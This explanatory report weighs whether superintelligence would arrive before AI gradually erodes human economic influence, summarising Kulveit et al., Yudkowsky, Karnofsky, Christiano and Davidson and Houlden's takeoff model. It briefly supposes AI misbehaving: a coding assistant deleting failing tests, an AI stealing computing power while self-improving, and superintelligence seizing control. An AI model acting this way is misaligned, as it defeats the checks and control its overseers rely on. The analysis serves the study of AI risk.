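# Whether superintelligence would arrive early enough to prevent gradual economic disempowerment

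## What are gradual economic disempowerment and superintelligence?

Gradual economic disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their work and then their economic decisions. It happens without anyone seizing power. Firms, governments and households make ordinary choices to use AI where it is cheaper or better, and together those choices leave people with little say over what the economy produces and for whom. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

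Some people expect superintelligence to arrive before the slow loss of human influence is complete, because an AI able to do nearly everyone's job could presumably do an AI researcher's job as well. To judge that claim, one has to know when that process counts as complete and when to start measuring the time to superintelligence.

The best-known account of the slow process is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In it, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that steady, incremental improvement in AI would be enough to disempower humanity permanently, even if no AI system ever plotted anything. The paper first appeared in January 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML. Most work on catastrophic AI risk at the time dealt with deliberate misuse or with an AI system that deceives its makers and then abruptly seizes power. The idea has since reached a general audience through coverage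 such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

### How people would lose economic influence

The argument begins with why economies serve people. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Firms and governments also need human labour and thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

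In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending about 70%, which gives a sense of the dependence. The two shares overlap because the first counts money when people earn it and the second counts it when they spend it. Workers' share fell from 64.9% in 1970 to 59.2% in 2019 and 56.8% in 2023, according to *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* from FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service. The consumer spending share has held up better. FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* puts consumer spending at $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly 68% of a GDP of about $33 trillion.

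If AI can do a growing part of the work more cheaply than people can, a firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty will have higher costs than rivals that replace theirs, and will lose customers to them over time. The same pressure applies to decisions. If an AI system sets prices or places orders better and faster than a manager, a firm that still requires a manager's approval is at a disadvantage because of the delay. This can happen even if no executive wants a world without human workers, and executives who resist it may end up running smaller firms.

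How smoothly the change would go depends on how firms combine people and machines. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of firms that employ both, describes two cases. In one, firms mix the two and gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. In the other, the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, and a small improvement in AI can put the all-human firms out of business once machine production becomes cheaper. So displacement that is gradual across the economy could still be sudden in a particular industry. Which case fits a given industry is an empirical question that the model doesn't settle.

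Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path on which wages rise at first and later collapse. An accountant whose software does the bookkeeping can take on more clients, and the advice only the accountant can give becomes more valuable. Once AI gives equally good advice, though, clients have little reason to pay a person more than the AI costs. Workers also lose bargaining power, because a strike only works against an employer who needs the strikers.

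Lower wages then mean less spending, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary households want. A firm that cuts a job saves the whole wage, while the lost spending is spread across every seller in the country, so no single firm gains by keeping workers to protect consumer spending. Firms also buy chips, power stations and warehouses from each other, and an economy could in principle keep growing on these purchases while depending less and less on households. People who own shares or land would still have an income, though it is disputed whether that would preserve their influence.

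A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and at least somewhat content. That reason is much weaker if its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such a government to care less about representing its citizens. They compare this with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. It makes the same comparison, describing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are both fairly rich. They show instead that a state can keep its citizens comfortable and still give them little say in how it governs.

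Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so resource money alone does not undo representative government. But Norway still needs its workers, and the worry is that AI would remove that need too.

People might notice this process and stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures behind it reinforce each other. Voters could try to use the state to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing people would have more and more money to influence legislation and public opinion. AI could also give governments new ways to shape what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Society's usual means of correcting the economy would therefore weaken as the economy drifts away from human interests. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

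This argument is about incentives, and every step is conditional. AI has to become better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including new kinds of work that appear, and laws and customs must fail to prevent it from displacing them. The incentives also don't determine how quickly one step follows another, so a reader could accept the whole mechanism and still expect it to take five years or fifty.

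### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can mean two quite different outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for an outcome in which people stay comfortable, and may even become richer, but AI systems handle so much of the economy that people no longer have real influence over its direction. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs such as food and shelter.

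The first could turn into the second. Suppose everyone lives on a generous public payment while AI-run industry keeps growing and bidding for land and energy, which raises rents and electricity prices. Institutions that no longer depend on the people receiving the payment would decide whether it rises too. Because keeping billions of people alive and well takes a lot of resources, the paper treats human extinction as a possible end of a process that may have begun with rising living standards.

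Relative disempowerment would be hard to see in the usual statistics, because output and consumption could both look excellent. Formal institutions might look fine as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. Parliaments and boards would still meet and vote, but on proposals that AI systems had drafted and that no member could properly assess.

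Both outcomes differ from power concentration, in which a few people gain control and most lose it. A company owner who directs a workforce of AI systems has gained power. In the full version of gradual disempowerment, that owner eventually loses it too, because owners who overrule the AI systems do worse than those who let them decide. In the early years, gradual disempowerment and power concentration would probably look much alike.

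### Four stages that people often confuse

When discussing AI and jobs, people often conflate task automation, worker displacement, a fall in labour's share of income, and a permanent loss of influence. These are best thought of as stages, although one does not have to lead to the next.

Suppose a translation agency employs ten translators. When software begins to write the first drafts and the translators correct them, AI has automated a task. The translators may all keep their jobs, since cheaper translation may bring in more orders. If the agency later cuts its staff to three translators, it has displaced seven workers. If they find other work at similar pay, the economy as a whole looks much as it did before.

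The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it falls when pay grows more slowly than total income. If an economy's income doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' pay rises from 60 to 80, the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, although workers earn a third more than before. The US labour share has fallen less steeply. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). A different measure, which divides employees' pay and benefits by all income earned in the country, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share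 of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article adds that the decline does not necessarily mean Americans earn less, because much of it comes from profits growing faster than pay.

The labour share was falling before today's AI. In the FRED series, it fell from 63.7% in 2000 to 58.6% in 2010, which is most of the drop up to 2023. GDN Online (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing jobs abroad, and mentions automation and "potentially" AI only as more recent influences. Gradual disempowerment would also lower the labour share, but because other causes can do so too, the decline does not by itself show that gradual disempowerment has begun.

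Permanent loss of influence is a much stronger condition than any of these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), where a low value describes only one point in time. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A country where workers receive 20% of income, but voters can still tax AI companies and enforce the tax, is not permanently disempowered. The point of no return could come well before the last worker leaves, for example if societies stop training people for skilled work, and it might pass without anyone noticing.

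This last stage, when people lose their influence for good, is the one that matters for the dispute over timing. Layoffs at a software company are evidence of displacement, but only weak evidence of how close people are to that permanent loss. If superintelligence arrived after millions of people had lost their jobs but while voters and governments could still change course, it would have arrived before disempowerment was complete.

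### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the time between them

Human-level AI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could diagnose patients as well as a leading cardiologist and draft contracts as well as a leading lawyer. Many writers set a lower bar, such as matching a typical worker or being able to do a list of jobs. The definition used here leaves out physical work. A human-level system could still be unable to fix a pipe, so its arrival would not by itself mean that every plumber was replaceable.

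*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, which is similar to the definition above. Such a system might, for example, design new medicines better than the best pharmaceutical laboratory and also run companies better than the best executives. A program that is superhuman only at the board game Go is not a superintelligence.

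The takeoff interval is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If human-level AI appeared in January 2030 and superintelligence in January 2032, the interval would be two years. Bensinger and colleagues expect it to be short, partly because of what happened in Go. They write that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. Running a company or developing a drug lacks these advantages, so Go is better evidence that AI need not pause at the human level than of how long general AI would take to go from there to superintelligence.

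Finally, alignment means that an AI system acts as its developers or users intend. If someone asks a coding assistant to make a failing program pass its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Kulveit and colleagues also call an economy or a state aligned when it broadly produces what people want. Each firm's AI could faithfully follow its owner's instructions, such as to cut costs, while the economy as a whole gradually stopped serving people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

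## Why would superintelligence come before displacement had run its course?

A company with AI capable enough to replace nearly all human workers could also use it to improve AI. It could do this on its own, while displacement requires millions of employers to change how they work. AI might therefore reach superintelligence while most of the economy is still adapting to much weaker systems.

This timing argument is older than the debate about gradual disempowerment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in 2013 in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, when people were asking whether AI was the reason jobs were so slow to return after the 2008 financial crisis.

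### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought AI had little to do with the unemployment of those years. His example is an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so 30 units produce 10 hot dogs in buns. If a machine cuts the labour for a hot dog to 1 unit, the same 30 units produce 15 of each. Some hot dog makers move to making buns, and nobody has to stay unemployed. Similarly, over the past four centuries, farmers went from 95% of the population to 2% in developed countries without the other 93% ending up out of work.

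This depends on people having other work they can do more cheaply than machines. Horses had no such work left after the car arrived, and Yudkowsky considers whether the same could happen to people. If AI rose slowly through the range of human ability, he would defer to a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which wages first rise with automation and later fall. But he doesn't expect a slow rise. His answer to whether AI will eventually cause mass unemployment is "a moderately strong 'No'".

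He gives two reasons. First, automating most human labour should take advanced general AI, and AI that good could begin to improve itself, which would set off an intelligence explosion (rapid AI progress caused by AI doing AI research). Second, adoption lag, the delay between a technology being able to do a job and firms using it for that job, slows the spread of any technology through the economy, but it "wouldn't slow down an AI rewriting its own source code".

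A hospital that wants AI to read its X-rays has to choose a supplier, connect the software to its records, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. But an AI company that wants its newest model to help develop the next one can start the same afternoon. Law can hold back other technologies too. Yudkowsky, for example, thought it plausible that no city would ever have a fully robotic car fleet, because governments would insist on a human attendant in every car.

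The phrase about source code is dated, because developers now train AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out their abilities line by line. An AI that improves AI would therefore have to design training methods and test them on expensive chips. Adoption lag still wouldn't slow that work, but waiting for experiments might.

Yudkowsky was also writing about a more extreme outcome than disempowerment, in which AI crowds people out of the economy altogether. People could lose their influence over the economy while many of them still had jobs, so superintelligence might come in time to prevent mass unemployment but too late to prevent disempowerment.

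Even so, his argument seriously challenges *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, which is largely about how sustained technological unemployment would affect a society. One of the paper's authors has granted that faster progress would be a good objection to the scenario's plausibility. He still thinks the paper identifies an important problem, because aligning a society with its people's interests may be a separate task from aligning AI.

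### Would each improvement lead to the next?

An AI that can do AI research might still make slow progress. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much an AI would gain by using each improvement to improve itself further. He borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

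If k is 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is 2, the gain doubles each round and is about a thousand times larger after ten rounds.

The length of a round also matters. In the first artificial chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same arithmetic applies to AI, though Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about it. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would progress slowly even if every improvement were large.

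He sketches three possible worlds, and they have quite different consequences for jobs.

If k is below 1, progress fizzles out. In many areas of computing, performance grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would yield about 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those units to the original 1,000 would raise the yield only to about 6.915. Superintelligence doesn't arrive in this world, but Yudkowsky imagines that people also remain cheaper than AI, so AI never replaces most skilled workers.

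If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually does more of the world's thinking, and economic growth speeds up. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but slow enough to give people some chance to react. This case best fits gradual disempowerment, because AI spreads through the economy without any one system getting far ahead of the rest.

If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, an AI could improve its own software and buy or steal more computing power, getting far ahead before it needed any new factories. Yudkowsky expects this scenario, and the timing argument is strongest if he is right.

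He leaves out a case that would be bad for the timing argument: engineers might build human-level AI that is cheap to run, and progress might then stall. Cheap human-level AI is plausible because running another copy of a trained model costs far less than training it. Firms could then go on replacing people for decades without superintelligence arriving. So the timing argument requires both that AI become good at research and that this research keep producing more capable AI beyond the human level.

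Yudkowsky's main evidence that superintelligence would come first is from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence did not become drastically harder to increase. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified" and develops the argument later in the paper. But the evolutionary evidence only covers brains up to the human level, and the takeoff interval depends on how hard progress is above that level.

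### How good would the AI have to be?

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. That would include designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Yudkowsky thinks a much less capable machine could start an intelligence explosion, and his reasons bear directly on whether this would happen before job displacement was complete.

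Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, over the course of perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers understand far more but can try far fewer designs, and after about sixty years of AI research they had not set off an intelligence explosion. An AI might fall in between, with less insight than a good computer scientist but the ability to test many more ideas and immediately use each improvement to look for the next.

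As an upper limit on the ability needed to start an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky imagines an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but thinking faster and pursuing many lines of work at once. If such an AI could not build a better one, people presumably couldn't either. His median guess is that an explosion would require significantly less ability than this, but much more than that of an improved version of the software that already optimises computer code. He says the guess rests mostly on ignorance.

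Yudkowsky also considers the less favourable possibility that AI below the level of a human computer scientist might be useless for improving AI, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. People would then have to do most of the work until AI caught up with them, but it would only have to catch up in computer science. He notes that an AI could be very good at that before it was good at charming or manipulating people.

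That affects the timing, because much paid work depends on dealing with people. If an AI can start an intelligence explosion before it can win over a customer or calm a frightened patient, superintelligence could be on its way while salespeople and nurses still have secure jobs.

### Karnofsky's comparison

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar view without relying on a theory of self-improvement. His argument in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* starts from how hard it would be to make people permanently unemployable.

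Karnofsky expects that if AI replaced the more than 3 million truck drivers in the United States, they would find other jobs, since after centuries of automation the unemployment rate was about the same as it had been fifty years earlier. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. They could care for people who want human company, do fiddly manual work that robots are bad at, interview neighbours to gather hard-to-get information, or produce training data for AI where it struggles. These jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would make society richer and leave more money to spend on them.

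Karnofsky argues that by the time low-skilled workers had no such options left, AI and robots would have to be able to do everything that, say, 10% of people can do. That could require human-level language and logic, fine motor control, and skill in dealing with people. He doubts there would be a long gap between AI like this and AI that can do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do. He calls the more advanced AI PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement).

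Karnofsky sees "a solid chance" that PASTA would come first, because science may not require all the physical and social skills that low-skilled jobs do. Technology could then be advancing very quickly while almost everyone could still find some kind of paid work. He suggests that people who expect AI to replace unskilled workers decades before scientists may be assuming that the same tasks are easy or hard for AI as for humans.

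He presents the comparison as an intuition and doesn't estimate either date. It is most convincing about complete unemployability, which does seem to require AI to have almost every human skill. It is much less convincing about partial displacement, in which three million truck drivers, for example, might all find new work at half their old pay and lose a good deal of bargaining power.

### Does it matter if AI can do science but not care for a child?

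If PASTA could work without hands or social skills, the two milestones would not be simply linked. If AI could run a research programme but not look after a toddler, its success in research would be little help in predicting when it could replace childcare workers.

The timing argument doesn't depend on that link, however. It only requires that AI can do AI research not much later than it can replace most workers. If AI can do the research earlier, superintelligence has a longer lead over displacement. Suppose AI matches the best AI researchers in 2028 but doesn't match the best negotiators and therapists until 2032. Human-level AI, which has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks, would then arrive in 2032. By then AI would have been doing AI research for four years, so much of the acceleration would already have happened and the remaining step to superintelligence might be short.

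The lack of capable robots therefore strengthens the case that superintelligence would come before everyone was unemployable, but it gives less support to the claim that superintelligence would come before disempowerment. Managers, civil servants and financial analysts do much of the work through which people steer an economy, and hardly any of it is physical. AI could take over their decisions while plumbers and carers kept their jobs. A strike by carers would still do harm, so they would have some bargaining power, but little say over what firms build or how ministries spend.

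Much office work may also be easier for AI than research is. An insurance underwriter could be easier to replace than a make-up artist or a scientist. If AI could do ordinary office work ten years before it could do AI research, displacement would have a ten-year head start. Karnofsky's warning against assuming that AI finds the same things hard as we do applies here too, since choosing which of a hundred ideas deserves an expensive experiment might be unusually hard for AI. In that case, AI would become able to do research late.

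Displacement might also run its course first if replacing workers doesn't require general AI. Companies could train AI for one occupation after another, and a system trained to keep accounts might be no good at research. But AI research is also an occupation, and AI companies are unlikely to automate it last, because they have their own researchers' work to train on and a great deal to gain from automating it.

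### The argument in six premises

Put together, the timing argument runs as follows.

1. To replace people at nearly all work, employers would need AI close to human level across a wide range of tasks.
2. AI that good could also do AI research at least as well as the people who do it now.
3. With AI doing the research, superintelligence would follow soon afterwards.
4. Employers would take much longer than that to replace most workers, even with capable AI on the market.
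5. Any displacement that weaker AI caused in the meantime would leave people able to win back their influence.
6. Superintelligence would change the world so much that the slow process would no longer decide who holds power.

Premises 1 to 3 are about technology, though the third also depends on companies choosing to use AI this way and governments letting them. Premises 4 and 5 are about economics, and the fifth is partly about politics. Premise 6 is about what superintelligence would do.

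Yudkowsky and Karnofsky didn't need the premise about weaker AI, because they were asking about unemployment. Without it, the argument can't rule out gradual disempowerment. AI could be good at office work but mediocre at research. Over ten years, it could take over most decisions in firms and ministries, and voters could come to rely on it for their news. If people can no longer undo this by the time AI masters research, superintelligence will arrive too late to prevent disempowerment, however short the takeoff interval is.

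The last premise is also weaker than it may sound. Superintelligence could end the slow process by taking control itself, so one can accept the timing argument and be no more hopeful about the outcome. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects that a failure to align superintelligence could bring disaster sooner and more dramatically, and that gradual disempowerment would remain a major problem even if that disaster were avoided.

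### Comparing the two dates

Whether superintelligence comes first depends on four quantities. Let H be the date of human-level AI and T the takeoff interval. Let D be the date when displacement starts and L the number of years from then to the point of no return. Superintelligence comes first if

H + T < D + L

The dates in this table are invented and only show how the condition works.

| Displacement starts (D) | Years it takes (L) | Point of no return | Human-level AI (H) | Takeoff interval (T) | Superintelligence | Result |
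|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 | 2041 | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 | 10 years early enough |
| 2026 | 10 | 2036 | 2030 | 10 years | 2040 | 4 years too late |
| 2026 | 4 | 2030 | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 | 1 year too late |
| 2030 | 3 | 2033 | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 | 2 years early enough |

The condition is easier to use in the form T < L − (H − D), where H − D is the head start that displacement has over human-level AI, which is four years in the top row. If displacement takes 15 years, 11 are left when human-level AI arrives, so the takeoff interval must be shorter than 11 years. If displacement takes 10 years, only 6 are left, so a takeoff interval of 10 years is too long.

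The result depends only on the date of the point of no return, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about when displacement began. Someone who dates displacement from the first office software will also say that it has been going on for longer, and the two changes cancel out. In the third row, people lose their influence after four years, perhaps while most of them still have jobs, and even a one-year takeoff interval is too long for superintelligence to arrive in time.

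Some people go further than Yudkowsky and expect serious displacement to begin only a few months before superintelligence. If they are right, superintelligence would come before displacement had run its course, unless displacement took only months. They can still accept Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism as an account of what would happen if superintelligence never came. But their view requires AI to stay too weak to replace many people until just before it becomes superintelligent. Slower or more uneven progress would give displacement more time before superintelligence arrived.

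The table also treats the two dates as independent, which they probably are not. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes a scenario in which people retire because their labour is no longer worth much, hand real power to AI and eventually lose control of it. All of this could happen within years or decades of the first artificial general intelligence, rather than centuries, because AI speeds up change in general.

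Suppose again that displacement starts in 2026 and would take 15 years at its original pace. When human-level AI arrives in 2030, 11 years of change remain at that pace. If human-level AI makes the change happen five times as fast, the rest takes 2.2 years and people reach the point of no return in early 2032. A takeoff interval of one year would still bring superintelligence about a year before then. An interval of three years would bring it in 2033, which is too late, although it would have been eight years early at the original pace.

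## How long would the step from human-level to superhuman AI take?

How long the step would take depends largely on whether AI's contribution to AI research grows faster than improvements get harder to find. Since 2025, forecasters have built models that estimate both. Before that, people mostly argued about what the economy would look like on the way to superhuman AI.

### Would the economy speed up first?

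In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. If growth instead stayed at 3% or 4% a year until the year output doubled, the takeoff would be fast.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone built AI that could transform the world, someone would build slightly worse AI that was already worth a lot of money. In a published 2021 debate, Yudkowsky replied that AI might have little visible effect on the economy before that point, because regulation and slow adoption would hold back most uses of AI but not AI research. He had made a similar argument in 2013.

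A slow takeoff is worse for the timing argument than a fast one. An economy could hardly grow by 19% a year without AI in most workplaces, so AI would displace workers for several years before superintelligence arrived. If Yudkowsky is right that takeoff would be fast, most people would still have their jobs when superintelligence arrived.

Christiano now expects AI to advance much faster than he used to. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if his new forecast is right, the takeoff will probably be fast by his own test.

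### What happens when AI does all the research?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed public analysis of this question. The analysis starts from the moment when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour as before.

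They assume that the company gets no more chips after that point, so all further progress has to come from software, by which they mean better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a trained model. Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Three quantities determine how far and how fast this goes: the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software.

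The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. It would be far less than 900 times, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and the AI systems would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, averaging about 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a speed-up of about 10 times for software alone, since they attribute only half of recent progress to software and the rest to more computing power.

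A simple economic model gives a somewhat higher figure of about 15. In this model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median speed-up of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. Their median is lower than most of their estimates partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements. It is a judgement based on surveys and simple calculations, since nobody has yet seen AI take over research entirely.

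### Why would progress speed up or slow down after that?

Davidson and Houlden call the returns to research r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Software doubles when it improves as much as if the company could run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips.

If r is 2, software doubles twice by the time total research effort has doubled, so the company has four times as much AI labour. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as last time, but four times the labour finishes it in half the time, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, the company has only 1.4 times as much labour for twice the work, so progress slows down. The dividing line is r = 1, where labour grows as fast as the work.

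This leaves out the duplicated effort and the shared chips. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the research labour raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. They express this with a second number, p, which is the number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles, and put it at about 0.3. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. With p at 0.3, successive doublings differ much less in length than they would if extra labour were fully effective.

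The next table applies this formula. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an initial eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The table holds r constant, which makes the arithmetic simpler than in their model. Ten doublings correspond to 15 months of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and 24 correspond to three years.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 24 doublings |
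|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 9 months |
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 22 months | About 150 years |

Whether r is above or below 1 makes surprisingly little difference over ten doublings. The initial speed-up matters more. If the speed-up were 2 instead of 8, every time in the table would be four times as long. With no speed-up, the first doubling would take the usual three months, and ten doublings would take about 26 months at r = 1.2 and 46 months at r = 0.7. Over 24 doublings, though, small differences in doubling time build up, and a low r brings progress almost to a halt.

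The length of the step also depends on p. If extra labour were fully effective (p = 1), ten doublings starting at three months would take about 19 months at r = 1.2 and more than 13 years at r = 0.7. Davidson and Houlden use lower values of p, from 0.15 to 0.6.

### How well do we know r?

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start from a measurement by the research group Epoch AI, which found that each doubling of research effort had doubled the training efficiency of image-recognition software about 1.4 times.

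They then adjust the figure five times. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also make AI more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because their scenario has no growth in computing power for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer try out ideas on ever larger collections of chips. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as the easy discoveries run out.

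The measured part of r comes from image recognition. The adjustments nearly triple it, then lower it to below its starting value. Some adjustments draw on data, such as the reduction from 3 to 1.7, which comes from comparing two estimates of how quickly image software improved. Others are mostly guesses. A median of 1.2 is too close to 1 to be confident that progress would accelerate, and Davidson and Houlden put the probability of acceleration at only about 60%.

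Progress can't accelerate forever, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed number of chips. In the model, r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, progress speeds up until training has become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, then begins to slow.

One way to estimate how far AI is from the limit of learning efficiency is to compare it with people. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. If training the first AI that can automate research takes 10²⁸ operations, that AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. AI could also become more efficient than people, because human brains learn from relatively little data, much of it unrelated to AI research, and have slow connections between cells.

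Allowing for all this, Davidson and Houlden think software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times more efficient. At the recent pace of AI progress, getting there would take 6 to 16 years. They acknowledge that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork. The biggest past gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, an early language model.

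### How much progress would fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that it would happen within four months. The chances of ten years of progress were about 20% within one year and 10% within four months.

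A "year of progress" here means what AI gained in a typical recent year from better software and more chips combined. Because only software improves in the model, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. The estimate is cautious in leaving out gains from more chips, but less cautious in assuming that nobody pauses to check whether the new AI is safe or legal, or to work out what it is doing.

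The first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, came about three years after that. Davidson and Houlden think a similar jump from AI that already matched human researchers would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields.

For a larger jump, they use AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each of these 30 million systems and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and the median one. These systems would be superintelligent, at least in research. The chance of six years of progress within a year must lie between the 60% for three years and the 20% for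 ten.

Some earlier writers thought the step could be much faster than this. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper allowed for an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that days or weeks were plausible. Davidson and Houlden think that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and perhaps more than ten times as fast. They rule out thirty times unless someone finds a fundamentally different way of building AI.

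They also tested the objection that training time would slow progress. Companies often have to train a new model before they can use a better algorithm, and training takes months. If software improves every few weeks, training becomes the slowest step. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner, but that would leave less for making the AI more capable.

Davidson and Houlden assume that training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical run that accelerates, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles, and retraining raises this to six. The overall results hardly change, and the chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 57%. One reason is that the correction also makes slowdowns gentler, because companies can train for longer when progress is slowing.

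In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, but this version also uses more favourable values for r and for the distance to the limit. The increase may come more from those values than from the gradual start.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson and Houlden's model begins once AI can do all AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins earlier and follows AI through three stages. The group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The newer model allows for a wider range of timelines, including much slower ones.

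The first stage ends with an automated coder, AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when that would happen, the forecasters started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a coding task AI can complete, judged by the time the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extended the trend in these measurements and adjusted it for slower growth in chips and for the help AI already gives researchers. But they had to guess how long a task AI would need to be able to complete before it could replace a whole team of engineers.

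In the second stage, AI gets better at what the forecasters call research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder can build any experiment quickly but may build the wrong ones. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything human AI researchers do and makes them obsolete. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is at the start and how quickly it improves.

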